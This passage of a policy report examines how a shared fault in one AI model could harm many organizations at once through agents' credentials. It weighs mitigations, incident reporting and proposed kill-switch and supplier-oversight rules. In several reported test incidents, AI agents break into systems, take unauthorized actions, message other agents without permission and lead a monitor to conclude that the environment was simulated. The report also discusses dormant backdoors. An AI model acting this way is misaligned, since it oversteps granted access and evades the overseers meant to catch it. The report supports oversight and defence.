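In all of the incidents, the agents found credentials or broke into systems rather than misusing access that a customer had granted. In most cases, their test instructions were to attack something. They also ran without many of the protections that customers get. In its technical report, OpenAI says the settings were unlike those of its products and reports no effect on customers' data.

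Those protections might have made a large difference. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and system prompt could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of them.

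A hundredfold reduction is less reassuring if customers run a hundred times as many agents in similarly difficult situations. The filters may also be less useful against the misuse of granted rights, because an agent that creates an unnecessary account with its own credential may appear to be doing its job, while breaking into another company looks like an attack. The incidents could therefore overstate the risk that customers' agents will hack outsiders while providing little evidence about what those agents might do with access they already have.

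A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute was slightly closer to a case where a model is granted privileged access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the internet, where the model then took a series of unauthorized actions. Internet access is still very different from an administrator's credential, and the model again lacked its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

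### What evidence would help?

To find out whether customers' agents misbehave in the same period, someone would need to record each incident's date, the model snapshot and what the agent had just read. Suppose 10,000 organizations using one snapshot normally have a total of five incidents a week. If they had 50 one week, while similar organizations using another snapshot had their usual number, the likely cause would be something that affected only the first snapshot. If incidents rose in both groups, investigators should also look for a fault in a shared tool or a trigger that worked on both snapshots.

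A joint aim would leave different traces, which might include messages for agents elsewhere or steps that were useless for an agent's own task but helped another agent. Both happened in the OpenAI tests. Researchers could look for this behaviour by placing copies in several simulated companies, giving each copy ordinary credentials and a different job, and leaving open a way to communicate that nobody had mentioned. This experiment would be much more relevant than another hacking test, especially if cooperating didn't help the copies do their own jobs.

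Companies don't yet report such incidents in a consistent way. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate what motivated the most serious cases, ideally with independent researchers. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. In a statement that Muncaster quoted, OpenAI acknowledged that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment in training, testing or deployment. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, far more than in its first review, but the sources it listed were mainly evaluations, training environments and agents' logs, not customers' use.

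A period without incidents would be hard to interpret. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", the term Carlsmith had used for early misbehaviour that people can still correct. Carlsmith warned that warning shots could become rarer as models get better at predicting what people will notice, even if the underlying problem remains.

Investigators can also miss evidence they already have. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent communicating without permission, but the managers who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how important this was. At Anthropic, Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of the larger search. When Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor on the old incidents, it missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

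## What reduces the risk, and what does each measure cost?

The most reliable protection is to limit in advance what an agent can do, but each organization has to do this for itself. Providers and governments can protect many organizations at once, for example by releasing changes gradually or switching off a faulty model. However, gradual releases can delay urgent fixes, and switching off a model can interrupt work at organizations where nothing is wrong.

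| Measure | What it reduces | Whom it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Access | One organization | Agents get stuck when a task needs another right |
| Short-lived credentials | Access | One organization | Work stops if the system that issues them fails |
| Human approval for irreversible actions | Access | One organization | Staff time and delay |
| Staged release | Common causes | Many | Most customers wait longer for fixes |
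| Advance notice and choice of version | Common causes | Customers that use the time to test | Old flaws stay in use |
| Several models | Common causes | Depends on the arrangement | More connections to secure |
| Revoking credentials | Response time | One organization, or many if a supplier holds the credentials | Legitimate work stops too |
| Shared incident reports | Response time | Many | Organizations reveal confidential or embarrassing details |
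| Practice without the model | Harm during the response | One organization | Staff time |
| Central shutdown | Response time | Many | Every customer loses the service |

Measures that protect one organization also reduce total harm if many organizations adopt them. In the earlier estimate, a fault reached 300 organizations and harmed 150, because local controls failed at half of them. If better controls failed at only a tenth, the fault would harm 30. But it would still be present in every copy of the model, so any organization that relaxed its controls would be exposed again.

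### Limiting each agent's access

The guidance that CISA and its partners issued in May 2026 is mainly about what one organization can do. The full text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organizations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the bank's agent, which restarts payment servers and can read their keys. But the guidance also describes controls for high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organizations to give agents riskier tasks. The guidance is not legally binding, and it does not discuss what happens when many organizations depend on one model.

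An agent's permissions tend to widen unless someone keeps checking them. The guidance gives the example of a purchasing agent with access to a company's finances, email and contracts. The company reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker who later compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments. Narrower permissions would prevent this, but the agent would stop more often to ask for access, and busy staff might grant it too much.

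Short-lived credentials limit how long access lasts. An agent that needs administrator rights for three 20-minute jobs a day would hold them about 4 percent of the time if its credential expired after each job. If a shared fault struck 1,000 such agents at a random moment, only about 40 would have working administrator credentials. The benefit is much smaller against prompt injection, because an agent often reads the malicious text while it is doing the job. The benefit is larger against theft. Most of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked a day later, but tokens that expired within an hour would not have.

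Human approval takes the least staff time when it covers only actions that nobody can undo. If an agent takes 200 privileged actions a day and each takes three minutes to review, approving them all would take 10 hours of staff time. If 10 of them are irreversible, approving only those takes half an hour. The guidance recommends approval for system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records, and advises that people, not the agent, decide which actions need it. Approval matters even for small actions. When an assistant removed a stranger from a fitness-class waiting list, the user had not explicitly approved the removal and the assistant could not reverse it, according to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026).

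Nagaraj and Lee prove that detecting and reversing harmful actions is no substitute for preventing them when the harm is irreversible. Their proof assumes that no review can stop an irreversible action in time, which is false where a person must approve the action first. The result is therefore a good argument against relying on alarms, but not against approval rules.

The guidance also suggests having several agents check one another's work, and recommends their joint approval for actions with moderate stakes. It does not specify that the agents should run on different models, and copies of one model may all approve the same mistake.

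### Releasing changes gradually

In a staged release, a provider gives a change to a few customers first and waits before giving it to the rest. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 customers receive an update a week early, an update that causes obvious harm within days reaches only those 100. CrowdStrike's faulty file would have done far less damage if the company had released it in stages.

A rare fault could still get through a staged release because the few people who saw it might dismiss it as a one-off, as they might in customers' own tests. Staged release does almost nothing against a long-dormant fault. If a backdoor is triggered by a date six months away, every stage will look normal and all 10,000 customers will have the backdoor when the date arrives. Staged release would also miss a disposition that appears only when an agent learns that its provider is about to retire it.

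Releasing updates in stages also delays fixes. If attackers start exploiting a flaw within two days, a provider that spends a week on the first 1 percent of its customers leaves the other 99 percent exposed after attacks have begun. A provider could send urgent fixes by a faster route, but CrowdStrike sent out its faulty file by such a route.

Advance notice gives customers time to test a new version, and control over versions lets them refuse it or go back. The May guidance recommends keeping a way to return to an agent's last known good behaviour. For an API-served model, customers can go back only if the provider still runs the old snapshot, which takes up computing capacity. Customers that stay on the old snapshot also keep its flaws. Even so, letting customers choose their own date within, say, two months is safer than moving them all on the same day.

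### How many harmful acts before someone notices?

Suppose a fault makes agents at many organizations commit harmful acts one after another, and each act has the same independent chance, p, of being the one that somebody detects. Let E be the average number of acts up to and including the first detection. There is always at least one act, and with probability 1 − p nobody notices it and the count continues as before:

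E = 1 + (1 − p)E, so E = 1/p

If p, the chance of noticing each act, is 1 percent, an average of about 100 acts occur by the time one is noticed, compared with about 5 if p is 20 percent. The number varies widely, and at 1 percent there is a one in ten chance that the first 229 acts all go unnoticed.

More acts happen while people work out what is wrong and stop the agents. If there are 10 an hour across all the organizations, the average totals are:

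| Chance of detecting each act | Agents stopped after 6 hours | Agents stopped after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 160 | 110 |
| 20% | 65 | 15 |

Better detection removes about 60 percent of the harm when the response takes six hours, and about 86 percent when it takes one hour. An organization that buys a better monitor but has nobody available to act on its alarms at night therefore loses much of the benefit.

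This protection depends on the acts being spread out over time. If 1,000 acts occur over 100 days, each has a 1 percent chance of being detected, and the response takes six hours, the alarm will on average prevent about 900 of them. If all 1,000 occur in the same minute, someone will almost certainly notice at least one, but too late to prevent any. The alarm can still help people repair the damage. Narrow scope and human approval work equally well in both cases, although a reviewer who gets many requests at once may check them less carefully.

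The calculation also assumes that detections are independent. If every organization uses the same monitoring product, that product may detect a given kind of act everywhere or nowhere. An average detection rate of 20 percent could then mean an 80 percent chance that it detects none of the acts, however many occur.

Finally, the calculation assumes that one organization's discovery stops the agents everywhere. If 1,000 organizations each stop their agents only after detecting an act themselves, and each detects 1 percent of acts, the agents commit an average of 100 acts per organization, or 100,000 in total. Sharing the first warning could therefore prevent far more harm than any improvement in detection at one firm. But a provider that acts on every report will respond to many false alarms. If it waits for a second report, the average number of acts before it responds doubles, to 200 at a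 1 percent detection rate and 10 at 20 percent.

### Stopping the agents and working without them

An organization can stop its own agent quickly by revoking the agent's credentials. This also stops anyone who has copied them, which switching off the model would not do. A supplier that holds many organizations' credentials can help to cancel them all at once, as happened with Drift, but an intruder who breaks into the supplier can steal them all. To revoke credentials quickly, an organization has to know which ones exist. The May guidance recommends keeping a register of every approved agent and its keys, and refusing access to any key not on it.

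The guidance also recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Such rules could shorten the response from hours to seconds. They would sometimes stop useful work, and an attacker could trigger them to disable an organization's agents.

Staff have to do the agent's work when it is switched off, so organizations can practice this in advance. A hospital could spend one morning every three months creating accounts by hand, and a bank could have an engineer restart servers overnight. They might discover that the instructions are out of date or that only the agent has the necessary password. Practice takes staff time and doesn't prevent faults, but it makes an organization more willing to switch off an agent it has begun to distrust.

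### Does using several models help?

It depends on how an organization uses them:

| Arrangement | One provider has an outage | One model is compromised | Both models share an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second model is on standby | Work continues after a switch | Harm occurs until someone switches | No protection |
| Each model does different jobs | Some jobs stop | Harm is limited to that model's jobs | Both sets of jobs may suffer |
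| The second model must approve the first one's actions | Work stops unless there is a fallback | The second model may block the harm | The error gets through |

Suppose each of two models has a 1 percent chance of a serious compromise in a year, independent of the other. An organization that divides its jobs between them has almost a 2 percent chance of suffering a compromise, though each one would affect fewer systems. If both models must agree before anything happens, both have to fail to cause harm, as with the power station's two pumps. Even if a tenth of the failures are common to both models, the risk is about a ninth of what it would be with one model, so a second model can be worth having.

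Nobody knows whether a tenth is realistic for agents with credentials. Ross and colleagues found that capable models tend to behave alike, so there is better evidence that using several protects against outages and compromised providers than against shared errors.

Each extra model also needs its own account, credentials and tests. A gateway such as LiteLLM, which connects to all the models, must be secured too.

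Using several models within each firm can increase the number of firms that one fault reaches. If 5,000 firms use model A and 5,000 use model B, a fault in A can reach 5,000 firms. If all 10,000 use both, it can reach 10,000, though model A would control less at each. Having different firms use different models reduces a fault's reach more directly, but no firm can arrange that alone. In Nagaraj and Lee's theory, firms invest too little in prevention because part of the benefit goes to others. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that policy should limit shared dependence on any single foundation model.

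Such a limit could push firms towards worse models. Suppose every firm used the model that best resisted attacks in the second Gray Swan contest, and half then switched to the one that resisted them worst. Fewer firms would share any one weakness, but the average attack success rate would rise from 0.5 to 4.5 percent. Spreading firms among models that resist attacks about equally well would avoid most of this increase.

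Financial companies already face a similar choice with cloud suppliers. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reported that regulators and the companies' own risk officers see dependence on a few technology suppliers as a barrier to resilience.

### Switching a model off for everyone

A provider can contain a fault by stopping the model everywhere, as the Fable 5 withdrawal showed, but the interruption costs every customer money. Suppose a day without the model costs each of 10,000 firms $20,000, while the fault would cost each harmed firm $1 million. A one-day shutdown would then cost $200 million, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents harm at more than 200 firms. The provider would probably have to decide before knowing whether it would do so. If practice at working without the model halved each firm's loss from an interruption, the threshold would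 fall to 100 firms. Disabling one ability, such as creating accounts, might stop the harm at a much lower cost.

A central switch also gives whoever controls it power over thousands of organizations. An intruder who gained control could stop them all at once, and a government could use the switch to punish a company or its customers.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Lieu introduced as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026, would require such a switch in the United States. It would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop a system and to cut off particular accounts or kinds of use. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days.

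If the Secretary determined that a serious incident had occurred, they could order proportionate measures, up to a complete shutdown. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company that received an order could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the request, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill gives the company's customers no separate appeal. The company would have to notify customers as far as practicable, but the bill sets no minimum notice, so the bank might learn of the order only when its agent stopped.

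A supporter quoted in Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* argued that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes human control. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the concern that orders could interrupt business customers' work. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving customers to an earlier version. Moving to an earlier version would help against a faulty update, but that version might contain the same dormant fault.

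One kind of serious incident is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A thousand losses of $400,000 each would presumably qualify, but only if someone added them together. Another kind is a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This kind has no minimum damage, so it could cover a single agent that disobeyed an instruction in a hospital, which would give the Secretary wide discretion.

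But the definition excludes incidents during "structured testing". Lawmakers cited the attack on Hugging Face to support the bill, yet that attack began in a test, so it is unclear whether the emergency power would have applied. The power would also do little against open-weight models.

### Oversight of suppliers to banks

Britain and the EU have rules for technology suppliers that many financial firms depend on. As of early December 2026, neither had applied those rules to Anthropic or OpenAI.

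The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list of critical suppliers. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), the list has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Regulators can inspect them, demand information, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose fines. On December 2, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future, but gave no timetable.

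The authorities began by collecting financial firms' registers of technology contracts. These registers could understate the importance of model developers, because a bank that buys an agent from a software company may have no contract with the model's developer. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) notes that the list of critical providers is due to be updated yearly, so the authorities will have regular chances to correct this.

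Britain's Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. Financial regulators began overseeing them on July 13, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reported that Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the designations but said the government might later need to add specific AI firms.

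Some of these cloud companies also sell access to models, including Claude, and Google develops its own, so the rules cover part of the supply chain that brings models to banks. But British oversight covers only the resilience of the services these suppliers provide to UK financial firms, and a model can misuse a credential while the service remains available. Neither regime protects the hospital or the software firm.

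The concern about suppliers has some support. EU incident reports attributed a third of financial firms' technology failures to outside suppliers, according to Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. AI agents are probably a small part of this so far. Nearly nine in ten large euro area banks use generative AI, but European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde said most uses involve limited autonomy, according to the Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

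Both regimes leave financial firms responsible for the risks of the suppliers they use. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that this is not enough, because customers may never hear about the weaknesses a developer knows its model has, and the developer doesn't know how each customer uses the model. They would keep the customer mainly responsible but give developers and companies in between duties that match what they know and control. Microsoft, which would be subject to such duties, helped fund the research.

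### Duties to report incidents

The EU has a code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office within two days if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Reports should also cover related patterns found since the model's release, including near misses, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Reporting patterns is the most useful part for correlated access, because a single unnecessary account at the hospital would not count as a serious incident, but similar accounts at 500 organizations would form a pattern. The developer still has to notice the pattern, and some customers' contracts prevent it from keeping the records it would need.

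In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act gives organizations in 16 sectors 72 hours to report a major cyber incident to CISA. These reports could reveal the same fault at many organizations, but only if victims named the model and its version. CISA planned to finish the detailed rules in September 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rules were still pending that month, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes a separate proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would make developers report safety incidents involving their models.

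These deadlines suit investigating a fault better than stopping one. At 10 harmful acts an hour, 480 would occur in two days, 720 in 72 hours and 3,600 in the 15 days that the AI Kill Switch Act allows. To stop a fast-moving fault, the first organization to notice it would have to warn the provider directly within hours, and the provider would have to warn its other customers.
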